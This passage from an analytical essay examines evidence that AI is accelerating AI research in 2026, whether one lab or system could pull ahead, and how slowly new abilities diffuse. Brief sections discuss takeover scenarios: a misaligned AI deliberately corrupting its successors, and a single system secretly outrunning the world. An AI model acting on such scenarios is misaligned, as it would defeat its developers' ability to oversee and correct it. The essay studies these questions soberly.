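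Epoch AI's public scores support part of nostalgebraist's account. Anthropic's best models gained about 13 points a year from Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, and about 24 points a year from then to Fable 5.2. The second rate is 1.9 times the first, the same ratio METR found with internal data. OpenAI's scores fit the account less well. Its models gained about 15 points a year from o1-mini to GPT-5, and about 19 a year from GPT-5 to GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic's late start on reasoning training would hardly explain a second speed-up at OpenAI. However, a three-point error in the last score would account for more than half of the difference between OpenAI's two rates.

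Late reasoning training could produce a doubling without AI helping with the research, so a rise in benchmark scores alone cannot establish the cause. METR's judgement that AI is responsible depends on other evidence, much of it redacted. A new training method could also have started the acceleration in late 2025 and AI assistance kept it going, which would fit METR's view that the main cause changed over the year.

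It is also unclear whether the trend at Anthropic jumped, became steeper or did both. Mowshowitz notes that the public models alone could support a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview with the same pace before and after, but the unreleased models make this hard to defend. Including them raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 times to about 1.9 times. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one also fits the points quite well. In that case, part of the measured doubling would come from a larger model, and the lasting change of pace would be smaller.

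### From twice the progress to ten times the labour

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made researchers much more than twice as fast. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, works out how much faster in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Cotra did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

AI ability depends on both training compute and better algorithms. Suppose each used to contribute one doubling a year, for a total of two. To reach four doublings a year while compute still contributes one, algorithms must contribute three, or three times as many as before. If algorithms had contributed twice as much as compute, they would have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Because the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain, Cotra uses a range of two to three.

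Finding better algorithms also takes labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally and can partly replace each other, in which case research output grows with the square root of labour. Two to three times the output then takes four to nine times the labour. Faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so the labour needed keeps rising, and Cotra guesses that it is now about tenfold. Each existing researcher would have to do everything ten times as fast, because ten times as many researchers would get in each other's way.

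The amount of code Anthropic's staff produce gives a similar estimate. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that each engineer contributed eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as before, and said this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. Infobae reported in October that a securities filing put the third-quarter figure at over 45 times the 2024 level. A formula from METR (2026) converts such figures into researcher productivity, assuming that coding used to take half of a researcher's time and that the new code is as good as the old. Under this formula, an eightfold increase in code makes a researcher 2.8 times as productive, and a 45-fold increase about 6.7 times, within Cotra's range. But the volume of code grew more than fivefold between two successive quarters, and it is hard to believe that research itself sped up that much.

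Cotra's answer depends on how well labour can replace experiments. If the elasticity of substitution between them were 0.8 instead of 1, researchers would need to be about 5 to 14 times as productive. At 0.5, even unlimited labour would at most double research output, which is the bottom of Cotra's range. So if METR is right about the doubling and its cause, a shortage of computing power has not limited research as severely as some models allow. The shortage could still limit research that severely later if the elasticity is below 1.

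From here, Cotra argues that the acceleration could compound. More able models speed up researchers further, who then produce still better models sooner. A naive extrapolation, in Cotra's words, implies superintelligence within a year. This needs several assumptions beyond METR's finding:

- AI's help must grow faster than research gets harder.
- Labour must keep replacing experiments about as well as it does now.
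- Each new model must arrive soon enough to help with the next.
- Gains on well-specified tasks must carry over to the work of choosing what to research.

METR's evidence bears on only some of these. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, although Anthropic redacted the details. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though Anthropic researchers described "signs of life" there. One year of faster progress therefore shows that the loop may have begun to matter, but not that each turn of the loop adds more than the last.

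### Google's steadier line

Google DeepMind found no comparable speed-up in its own work. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) describes the company's findings from October 2026, the month it published its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). AI was writing most of the company's production code, but a human still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, and the company's internal index of model ability had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

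Koray Kavukcuoglu's remark in late November that recursive self-improvement was a major factor in the laboratory's recent progress does not necessarily contradict this. He may have been describing newer work, or using the term broadly to cover any help from AI. AI could also be a major factor without changing the trend, because if research keeps getting harder, a laboratory may need increasing help from AI just to maintain its pace.

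Google's result makes it less likely that any laboratory where AI writes most of the code will double its pace. It is weaker evidence about Anthropic, which may use stronger models more widely. The two companies also measure progress on different internal indices, which outsiders cannot fully check. If AI assistance sped up Anthropic, Google should see a similar acceleration once its researchers hand over as much of their work to AI.

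### Are people discovering more?

If AI is speeding up research, people should be making more discoveries, in AI and elsewhere. In METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026), Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush used public records to check whether the rate of discovery had changed around January 2026. They did not examine whether AI was responsible for each discovery.

| Record | Before | 2026 |
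|---|---|---|
| Security flaws in cURL, a data-transfer program | 9 in 2025 | 36 by 24 June |
| Flaws in OpenSSL, an encryption library | 6 in 2025 | 39 by 5 August |
| Flaws in the Firefox browser | 210 in 2025 | 342 by 4 August |
| Flaws reported by Microsoft | 1,243 in 2025 | 1,927 by 11 August |
| New combinatorics preprints | 368 a month in 2025 | 743 in July |
| Chess program Stockfish, on fixed hardware | About 50 Elo points a year since 2013 | No sign of acceleration |

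Reports of security flaws rose sharply, but the more serious categories generally grew less. In the first half of 2026, the number of reported flaws rose 45% over the previous six months, while the number that attackers were known to be exploiting rose only 10%. Exploitation can follow discovery by months or years, so the gap may narrow. Only some of the increase is explicitly credited to AI. Of the 36 flaws in cURL, 15 carry some mark of AI involvement, compared with only 1.3% of Microsoft's.

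Progress in mathematics had sped up somewhat by August, and the field has moved much further since. In October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from one model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026).

The work closest to AI development showed the least change. Cunningham and Rush followed seven long-running efforts to make algorithms more efficient and found no clear acceleration in any of them. In the nanoGPT speedrun, people compete to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible. The record time has fallen about 700-fold since 2019, but the five improvements credited to AI account for a fairly small share of that. An AI system cut the record time for training an image classifier by about 23%, which is not unusual by historical standards.

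These results seem to count against a software intelligence explosion, but the public record may miss the most relevant discoveries. Laboratories have good reason to keep better training methods secret. They have disclosed a few internal gains. For example, a training process that GPT-5.6 Sol launched and monitored made OpenAI's models more than 15% more efficient at generating text. Anthropic also limits how much its public models help develop frontier language models, so outsiders may be competing in speedruns with weaker tools than its staff have.

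Cunningham and Rush suggest that spending could also explain part of the pattern. Companies have paid heavily for AI to search for security flaws, and nobody has spent comparable sums on a chess program. If spending is the main reason, more of it should produce similar acceleration in other fields where answers are easy to check. If AI is instead worse at finding better algorithms, the loop is weaker than AI's successes elsewhere suggest.

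### Delegated work and faster progress

In a September 2026 post about the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

Arvind Narayanan, the computer scientist who calls AI a "normal technology", replied in a Substack note that month that delegating tasks to AI is several steps away from speeding up progress. The gains could disappear at several points. A researcher may delegate a task that took little time anyway, or spend the time saved on checking the result. Even if the task is finished sooner, the experiment may have to wait for chips, and a completed experiment may not lead to a better model. A better model speeds up the next round of research only if it helps with whatever is now holding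 research back.

The 26% therefore measures how people work, and its growth is hard to extrapolate. Mowshowitz quotes Todd's forecast, based on Anthropic's data, that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might be close to fully automating it by the end of that year. A straight line from 1% in February to 26% in August would reach 50% in February 2027, and a standard S-curve through the same two points would reach it in October 2026. Neither projection accounts for the possibility that the remaining tasks are the hardest to delegate.

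In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do in a real laboratory. Naam compares the length of task that models should complete, judging by their benchmark scores, with data on actual work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark estimates for the same models are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best models available on 1 September 2026, the benchmarks imply a task length of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's estimate of about 9 minutes.

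This is strong evidence against reading a time horizon as the length of job a company can safely hand to AI, but weaker evidence against rapid progress. If horizons on real work were always 33 times shorter than on benchmarks, and benchmark horizons doubled every four months, real work would be about 20 months behind but improving at the same rate. Naam's more important claim is that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than expected from the benchmarks.

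Four months is a short period, and the tasks may have changed during it. Staff tend to give better models harder work, so the success rate on tasks of a given length can stay flat while the models improve. Naam also discusses the objection that some of the tasks may have been impossible. Testing each new model on the same sample of real tasks, under the same conditions, would show whether the gap is growing. Naam uses little data from Anthropic because the company has published less than OpenAI, so his comparison does not directly contradict METR's finding.

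METR's newer tests point to a similar weakness. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports evaluations of public models on abilities that matter for AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added longer and more open-ended tasks and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Choosing a research direction needs the same kind of judgement. An AI system that lacks it can still speed up research by carrying out people's ideas, but people have to supply those ideas and recognise the good ones.

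### A step or a loop?

Progress at Anthropic has probably sped up, and AI plausibly caused much of the speed-up. The evidence that the speed-up is already compounding is much weaker. A one-off improvement and a compounding loop can look the same for a year but lead to different forecasts. Suppose the old pace was 15 index points a year and the pace in October 2026 was 30, close to the 29 a year on METR's chart. The table shows how many points would then be added in three possible futures.

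| What happens after October 2026 | 6 months | 12 months | 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| The boost ends and the old pace returns | 7.5 | 15 | 22.5 |
| The faster pace continues | 15 | 30 | 45 |
| The pace keeps doubling every year | 18 | 43 | 79 |

With scores uncertain by about three points, six months would be enough to notice a return to the old pace, but telling a steady faster pace from one that keeps doubling would take closer to a year. Even then, the index might not show the difference. METR notes that models increasingly reach the top of Anthropic's benchmarks, and once they do, real acceleration can look like a slowdown.

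The loop could also still be running even if progress stayed steady, with AI's contribution rising only fast enough to offset the growing difficulty of research.

Scores alone may not show what caused the speed-up, but other observations could. If it came from devoting a growing share of computing power to reinforcement learning, it should fade when that share stops growing. If it came from AI assistance, it should follow the internal release of stronger models, after a delay for new experiments and training runs, and appear at other laboratories as they automate similar work. A laboratory could also test the effect directly by randomly assigning its newest model to some research teams and an older one to others, then comparing how much each team improved the next system. Repeating the trial with each new generation of models would show whether the effect was growing, as it must in a compounding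 loop.

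## Will the change come from one system or from many?

Most of the evidence for a second speed-up comes from one company, so it matters whether a single developer or system could leave everyone else behind. Good imagined one machine designing the next. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, published in *Science*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) call that picture "almost certainly wrong" in its most basic assumption. They predict an explosion among eight billion people and hundreds of billions of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. They expect intelligence to grow as a city does, through more and richer connections. Their argument draws on the history of intelligence, what happens inside today's reasoning models, and how people and agents already work together.

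### Were the earlier leaps social?

According to Evans and colleagues, each earlier leap in intelligence created a new kind of group and did not require a better brain. Primate intelligence rose with the size of the social group. Language let knowledge build up over generations. Writing, law and bureaucracy let institutions plan further ahead than any member could. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts did not understand their role in the economy, but the system still worked. Language models learn from the written record of all this, so Evans and colleagues see them as the next stage of a social process.

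Group living and brain growth are hard to separate in human evolution, because living in groups may be the reason brains grew. In *Hard Takeoff*, a post from the 2008 debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky points out that hominid brains grew about fivefold in five million years, and that four chimpanzees do not add up to one human.

Yudkowsky also explains that people tackle big problems in groups because nobody can build one big human. A thousand scientists who have each read part of a field must exchange ideas in words, while a single mind that had read all of it could connect the ideas directly. If splitting thought among several brains were more efficient, he writes, evolution would have given humans "four chimpanzee heads that argued with each other". That proves little, since evolution had no easy path to four heads. But software isn't limited by skull size or speech, so people's history of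 solving problems in groups is weak evidence about AI. There is no evidence for Yudkowsky's alternative of a single large mind either, because nobody has compared a hundred people with one mind fifty times the size of a human's.

### Debates inside a model

The second step relies on *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026), a study that shares two authors with the essay. The researchers gave 8,262 problems to two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and to four models without reasoning training. They then used another AI model to search the written reasoning for signs of conversation, such as questions followed by answers, changes of viewpoint, disagreement and reconciliation.

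On the same problems, after adjusting for text length, DeepSeek-R1 was about 35 percentage points more likely than its non-reasoning counterpart to ask and answer its own questions, and 21 points more likely to change viewpoint. For QwQ-32B, the differences were 46 and 38 points. The AI judge agreed fairly well with a human rater. Kim and colleagues also tested the judge on 1,196 human debates with the speakers' names removed. It assigned 82% of the words to the right person when there were two speakers and 69% when there were four. The judge can therefore tell real people apart, but this test cannot show that a model's text has several speakers.

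To test whether the conversational style matters, the researchers used a smaller model with eight billion parameters. They found a pattern of internal activity that accompanies words such as "Oh!" in conversation, and strengthened it while the model solved 1,024 arithmetic puzzles. Accuracy rose from 27.1% to 54.8%. Pushing the pattern the other way lowered accuracy to 23.8%.

This is evidence of cause and effect, but it doesn't clearly show that conversation is the cause. Strengthening a randomly chosen conversational pattern beat strengthening a randomly chosen non-conversational one by only about four points, so most of the gain is specific to the one pattern the researchers picked. Strengthening that pattern also made the model check its answers and abandon bad approaches more often. In the researchers' statistical analysis, these habits account for a little over a fifth of the effect.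 The intervention produced the rest in some other way, and a second "voice" is only one possible explanation.

Kim and colleagues also trained a model with three billion parameters on the puzzles, rewarding only correct answers and the right format. Its accuracy rose from near zero to about 58%, and it began to question and contradict itself without being rewarded for it. Models first trained on dialogues learned faster than those first trained on monologues about the same problems. In one model family, the dialogue version reached 38% accuracy after 40 training steps, while the monologue version reached 28%. In another, they reached 40% and 18% after 150 steps. But in the first family, a model with neither kind of preparation eventually caught up with the dialogue version, which suggests that the dialogues sped up learning without raising the accuracy the model could eventually reach.

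Other researchers doubt that such text reveals how a model reasons. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, warn that treating it as human-like thinking causes confusion about the models and leads to questionable research. Valmeekam and Palod (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, trained models from scratch on worked solutions whose steps had nothing to do with the problem. These models did about as well as those trained on correct steps, and better on unfamiliar kinds of problem. The result does not refute the puzzle experiment, which used different models and tasks, but it does show that intermediate text can help a model for reasons unrelated to what the text appears to mean.

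Even if the internal debates are exactly what they look like, they take place inside one model trained by one company. Kim and colleagues decline to say whether the text is a discussion among simulated people or one mind imagining a discussion. Good's argument would work in either case, since the ability to hold such debates internally makes a single machine more capable. The study gives some support to the idea that varied viewpoints improve reasoning, but hardly any to the idea that the explosion will involve many systems.

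### People and agents together

The third step is easier to observe. Evans and colleagues call mixed groups of people and machines "centaurs". In these groups, one person may direct many agents, or one AI system may serve many people. An agent with a hard problem can copy itself, give each copy part of the work and combine the results. In a large system, the roles matter more than who fills them, just as a court needs a judge and a jury but can function with different people in those roles.

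This describes how the work is organised, but it is little help in predicting who will come out ahead. Companies and states are both groups, yet a single company can dominate a market and a single state can dominate a continent. Similarly, one laboratory with a million agents would count as a centaur and could still progress faster than everyone else.

### Could one project outrun the world?

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated this question in 2008. According to Kaj Sotala's *AI-Foom Debate Summary* (2013), Hanson put the odds that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful below 1%, while Yudkowsky put them above 10%. Hanson thought the first machines to match people would be digital copies of human brains. He could not see how the leading project would be much more than a year ahead, or how its owners could do more than become extremely rich.

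Yudkowsky's case for one system depended on improvements staying in the system that made them. AI systems with different designs store what they learn in different ways, so a system could change its own code far more easily than it could sell the change to another. The gains would then compound in one place. He also doubted that AI would consist of many narrow specialists that matched people only collectively, which he compared to an economy able to make toasters but nothing else. And even if AI systems did learn to trade improvements, humans could not install them in their biological brains, so humanity would be like a country in which no one can invest.

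Hanson answered with a thought experiment about a company called UberTool, which claims its tools improve one another so quickly that it will soon dominate most industries. Few people would believe the claim. The nearest real case he could find was that of Douglas Engelbart, a computing pioneer who set out in 1962 to build tools that would make people better at intellectual work, including toolmaking. Engelbart's ideas lasted, but his team never became radically more productive and lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson thought this was because good tools need thousands of small insights from a large community as well as a few big ones.

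Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's tools had affected too little of the work. If a tool accounts for 5% of a team's performance, making it 50% better improves the team by 2.5%. If it accounts for half, the same improvement makes the team 25% better, which may be enough for it to find the next improvement. But by the same arithmetic, a lone project that makes only 1% of the advances it uses would speed up by just 0.5% overall if it became 50% more productive. So the dispute depends on how much of its progress a project produces itself, which people could in principle measure.

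Hanson also argued from history that pioneers gain less with each major transition. A few thousand early humans are the ancestors of everyone alive. When farming spread, the incoming farmers supplied roughly 20% to 50% of the later population in the places he cites, because locals learned to farm too. Western Europe, where the Industrial Revolution began, increased its share of humanity's descendants by a factor of less than 2.5. Hanson attributes this pattern to people becoming better at copying one another and more dependent on trade. Descendants are an odd measure of power, though, and he concedes that Western Europe gained more in wealth.

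The two men were closer on timing than their odds suggest. Yudkowsky said his argument would still hold if the takeoff lasted two years. Hanson pointed out that if others could see the AI after one year, they would have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky thought keeping the AI secret for two years would be difficult but "hardly unheard-of".

### Drexler's services

In *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler proposed a form of AI self-improvement that doesn't depend on a single system improving itself. AI systems come out of research and development, which is a collection of tasks. As developers automate those tasks one by one, technology improves the process that produces technology. This eventually leads to a set of services that can do everything people can do, including developing new services. For Drexler, the ability to develop any service on demand is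 general intelligence, and no single system needs to have it.

Agents can still exist in this picture. Drexler's longer report, as quoted in EA Forum's *Comprehensive AI Services*, describes them as "a class of service-providing products" rather than the natural engine of progress. Four years later, in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, he judged that his abstract model fitted reality quite well, although language models were very different from anything he had expected.

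Yudkowsky correctly predicted that broad ability would not come mainly from specialist systems. A single language model can write code, discuss chemistry and translate. But Drexler's description of how AI improves is still accurate. Engineers, coding agents, data pipelines and test suites together produce the next model, and no existing system rewrites itself alone. His description doesn't settle who owns the services, and one company can own them all.

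### Many copies, few opinions

When a laboratory runs a thousand agents, they are usually copies of one model or of a few closely related ones, so they share many of the mistakes that come from their training. If the errors of any two copies have a correlation of ρ, the average of n copies' judgements is only as accurate as the average of n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent judgements.

| Correlation between errors | 10 copies are worth | 1,000 copies are worth | Unlimited copies are worth |
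|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1,000 | no limit |
| 0.05 | 6.9 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2 | 2 |

Even a modest correlation between copies makes almost all of them redundant as judges. Letting them talk does not reliably help. In one test in *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), ten copies of a small reasoning model debated each of 100 problems for three rounds. They got 90 right, compared with 85 for a single copy, but used 14.6 times as much text and still tended to conform to one another. *When Models Choose the Question* (2026) cites findings that larger groups of agents developed shared conventions and collective biases, and that constant communication was associated with settling on an idea too early.

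Copies of one model are far more useful for carrying out work than for making judgments. A thousand copies can search a thousand places at once, and where a computer can check each result, their shared tendency to make mistakes slows the search but does not make the answer wrong. Much of AI research can be checked this way, but the choice of what to research cannot, so a laboratory that relies on copies of one model for such choices may repeat one mistake on a large scale.

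### How a faster loop widens a lead

Shared flaws are a weakness of a concentrated explosion. The main reason to expect one anyway is that, as Ord notes, a faster loop increases the leader's advantage. The size of the increase depends on the shape of the growth curve. Using two of the growth rules from the earlier worked example, the table shows how many times as able the leader is as a rival that follows exactly the same path three months later.

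| Growth rule | 6 months | 1 year | 15 months | 1.4 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential (p = 1) | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Hyperbolic (p = 1.5) | 1.6 | 2.6 | 6.4 | 345 |

A leader three months ahead of its rival keeps a constant relative advantage under exponential growth, but under hyperbolic growth that advantage goes from slight to enormous. The rival still reaches each level of capability three months after the leader, unless somebody stops it. Whether one system or several end up dominant therefore depends on what the leader can do, and chooses to do, in those three months.

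A leader could also stay ahead by owning more chips. Few companies can pay for the computing power that leading models need. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Anthropic alone had disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. If AI does more of the research, chips increasingly replace staff, and a newcomer with brilliant people but little computing power has less chance than it would have had ten years earlier.

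### What 2026 looks like

So far, the leaders have stayed close, with Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied on the ECI. If Anthropic and OpenAI kept up their recent rates of about 24 and 19 points a year, Anthropic would be about five points ahead after a year, which is equal to about two and a half months of its own progress. That lead would be far smaller than the one Yudkowsky imagined in 2008. Public scores leave out the stronger models that laboratories keep for internal use, so the real gap could be larger, or another laboratory could be ahead.

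The best open-weight models, most of which come from Chinese companies, are some months behind the leading systems. This counts against Yudkowsky's expectation that improvements would stay where they were made. The leading systems turned out to have similar designs. Developers can also train a model on a stronger model's answers, a technique called distillation, which in effect passes one system's learning to another. Hanson listed information leaks and shared standards among the things that keep competitors close, and events have supported him on this point. But laboratories no longer publish many of their best training methods, which raises the share of progress that each makes in-house.

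Large teams of agents from one developer produced some of the year's most striking results. Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) describes how dozens of agents, under one researcher, wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Mathematicians had found the proof itself decades earlier. In September the company said that about 950 Claude agents, searching DNA databases for 21 hours, had found an enzyme system resembling the gene-editing tool CRISPR. CNN reported that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called the result "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work the team there had shared with Claude. Mestre did not allege deliberate copying, but thought people had probably guided the search more than Anthropic suggested.

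Both sides can cite these cases as evidence. The work involved many agents, human direction and a great deal of earlier human knowledge, much as Evans and colleagues would expect. It also took place within one company that controlled the model, the chips and the announcement.

### Three meanings of "many"

The word "plural" can refer to the number of systems, owners or different values that the systems pursue, and a situation that is plural in one of these senses is often not plural in another.

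| Arrangement | Systems | Owners | Values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good's ultraintelligent machine | One at a time | One | One set |
| 950 copies of Claude on one project | Many | One | Roughly one set |
| Leading laboratories close together | Many | A few | A few sets, possibly similar |
| An open-weight model that anyone can download | Many | Many | One set at first, but owners can retrain it |
| Hanson's economy of copied human brains | Many | Many | Many sets, changing under competition |

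Evans and colleagues mostly argue that the change will come from many systems, and the facts of 2026 support this. Ownership is less widely spread than the systems themselves. The evidence is weakest on whether the systems' values differ, and having many agents does not guarantee that they do. Ord warns that during recursive self-improvement a single misaligned AI, meaning one with goals its developers did not intend, might deliberately corrupt all of its successors. Trillions of agents could then share the same aim.

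Variety might not protect what people care about either. Hanson expects values to keep changing as minds compete, and gives the example of copied people who are only mildly upset at dying because other recent copies live on. He did not find this terrible, but Yudkowsky objected that a future in which almost nobody shares one's values will contain very little that one values.

These distinctions don't determine how fast the change will be. Evans and colleagues say that the intelligence explosion is, in a real sense, "already here", but they give no growth rate and no date at which anyone could check the claim. Hanson's world has no dominant machine, yet its economy doubles about every month. In the hyperbolic example, a dozen laboratories spread over three months would each go from an ability of 23 to 19,800 in less than five months, which nobody outside them would experience as gradual.

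Outsiders could track the delay between the first laboratory to reach a given score and the second. At 15 index points a year, a three-month delay is a gap of just under four points. If the pace doubles, the same delay becomes a gap of seven and a half points, and the second laboratory has to cut the delay to about six weeks to stay as close in points as before.

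## How fast do new abilities change the economy and daily life?

A new AI ability changes little outside laboratories until people put it to use. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2025) argue that this will take decades, even if AI research does not slow down. They compare AI to electricity, so they expect its eventual effects to be very large.

### Four stages, four speed limits

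Kapoor and Narayanan trace AI from the invention of new methods, through products people can use, to diffusion. They divide diffusion into early adoption by individuals and firms, and later adaptation of organisations, laws and habits. Narayanan's slides, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, list what slows each stage and what kind of evidence measures it.

| Stage | Example | What slows it | What measures it |
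|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | Large language models | Herding | Benchmarks |
| Products | An AI code editor | Unreliability; the "last mile" of making a method useful | Studies of how much the product helps |
| Early adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Learning curves; safety | Surveys |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Changes to organisations, laws and norms | Economic indicators |

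Herding, the tendency of researchers to crowd around the same ideas and neglect others, can limit progress. Progress is also limited once AI has learned what people already know, because new knowledge about medicines or economic policy requires experiments on people and organisations. Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that societies will, or should, let AI developers expand such experiments quickly.

Their best example of slow product development is the self-driving car. Better software allowed more driving, which produced better data for improving the software. This loop took over two decades because developers could not safely make each round much larger than the last. The game-playing program AlphaZero improved through a similar loop, but it took only a few hours of playing against itself to become better at chess than any human.

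People also take time to work a new product into their day. In August 2024, 40% of US adults were using generative AI, but workers used it for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours, which raised labour productivity by an estimated 0.125% to 0.875%. These figures imply that using AI made an hour of work about 25% more productive. At that rate, even constant use by every worker would have raised productivity by only about a quarter, so both use and the benefit per hour had to grow before AI could transform the economy.

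Adoption is even slower where mistakes can cause serious harm. Kapoor and Narayanan examined about 50 uses of machine learning to predict how individuals will behave, such as whether someone will commit a crime. Most used simple statistical techniques that are decades old. Newer methods can fail in ways that developers miss. A tool from the health software company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, looked accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which revealed the answer in testing but didn't help in real use.

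### How factories adopted electricity

The usual model for the adaptation stage is the electrification of American factories. In *Computer and Dynamo*, the economic historian Paul David used it to explain why computers had raised measured productivity so little.

Thomas Edison built generating stations in New York and London in 1881, and within a few years electric motors were driving factory machinery, according to BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?* Yet Devine (1983) calculated that in 1900 electric motors provided less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, while steam engines still provided about 80%. Homes adopted electricity no faster, with 3% having electric lighting at the turn of the century, according to Faster, Please!'s *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*,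 find that electricity's share of factory power then rose to just over 50% in 1919 and nearly 80% in 1929.

Factory owners had good reasons to delay switching to electric power. Their buildings were designed around steam, with long overhead shafts and belts that carried power to the machines, and it did not pay to scrap a plant that still worked. Many owners added electric motors to turn sections of the old shafting. The large gains came when firms built new plants in which every machine had its own motor. They could then arrange machines in the order of the work, use lighter single-storey buildings, and alter one department without shutting down the rest.

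For about three decades, manufacturing output grew less than 1% a year faster than the labour and capital that went into it. Between 1919 and 1929, the difference jumped to more than 5% a year, and it rose in 13 of 14 industry groups. Diffusion was therefore slow for almost forty years and then produced a surge. Productivity figures in 1915 showed no sign that this was coming.

Electricity was one of several causes of the surge. Power companies had cut their prices, and the end of mass immigration from Europe had helped raise real industrial wages 50% to 70% above their level a decade earlier, which encouraged firms to reorganise. The effect was smaller in the whole economy than in factories. Across private business, the same measure of productivity rose about 22% over the decade, or 2% a year.

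The timing of electrification is therefore only a rough guide to the pace of AI adoption. A company that adopts AI doesn't have to write off buildings designed for steam power, because it can use the model over the internet. But it still has to adapt its job descriptions, approval procedures and staff skills to a new way of working, as managers did in the 1920s.

### What Kapoor and Narayanan have revised

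In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published in September 2025, Kapoor and Narayanan distinguished deployment from diffusion. A company can offer a new model to hundreds of millions of people in a day, but that is little indication of how many will use it or for what. Almost a year after OpenAI introduced reasoning models in ChatGPT, less than 1% of users chose one on any given day. OpenAI then released GPT-5, which switches to a reasoning model automatically, and use rose sharply. This supports their distinction, but also shows that one product change can sometimes remove a barrier to adoption.

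Kapoor and Narayanan had also dismissed the feeling that AI is spreading unusually fast as a cognitive bias, but they now think it has a real cause. Early internet users learned gradually over the years they spent waiting for cheaper computers and faster connections. People today can use each new AI ability immediately and have to keep deciding whether to. Kapoor and Narayanan believe that this instant access has made diffusion only slightly faster.

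The most important revision concerns recursive self-improvement, which the original essay barely discussed. Kapoor and Narayanan still expect laws, institutions and the pace of experiments to limit even an AI that improves itself, but they acknowledge that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI reaches that point. In May 2026 they wrote of mounting evidence that agents could do certain kinds of work for very long periods with little or no human help. The speed limits they describe also never applied to everyone, since an attacker can misuse AI without waiting for an organisation to adopt it.

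### Why the slowest tasks hold back the rest

The Baumol effect is another reason economists have to expect slow change: the tasks that improve least hold back overall progress. This would apply even if every firm adopted AI tomorrow, and it also limits partly automated research.

Suppose a surveyor spends four hours inspecting a house and four hours writing up the findings, and so completes one house a day. If AI does all the writing instantly, the surveyor can complete at most two houses a day, however good the AI's writing becomes. If AI only halves the writing time, each house takes six hours and output rises by a third. In general, fully automating a share *s* of the working time multiplies output by at most 1/(1 − *s*). The limit is 2 when AI does half the work, 10 when it does 90% and 100 when it does 99%, so most of the potential gain comes from automating the last small share of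 the work.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, model the whole economy in this way. If Y₁, Y₂ and so on are the outputs of the separate tasks, total output is

Y = (Y₁^((σ−1)/σ) + Y₂^((σ−1)/σ) + …)^(σ/(σ−1))

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Jones and Tonetti set it below 1, which makes every task essential, and they call the scarcest tasks "weak links". With two tasks and σ at 0.5, the formula reduces to 1/(1/Y₁ + 1/Y₂). If each task's output starts at 1, total output is 0.5, and making one task's output infinite doubles the total to 1, as in the surveyor example.

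In Jones and Tonetti's reading of American history, automation accounts for much of productivity growth. Once a machine takes over a task, the task improves at the pace of machines, which has been at least 3 percentage points a year faster than that of workers. They estimate that if machines had kept improving after 1950 but had taken over no new tasks, productivity in private business would have grown 87% less by 2023. They used a ChatGPT research tool to estimate when each task was automated, a method they call "heroic", and they describe the paper as preliminary.

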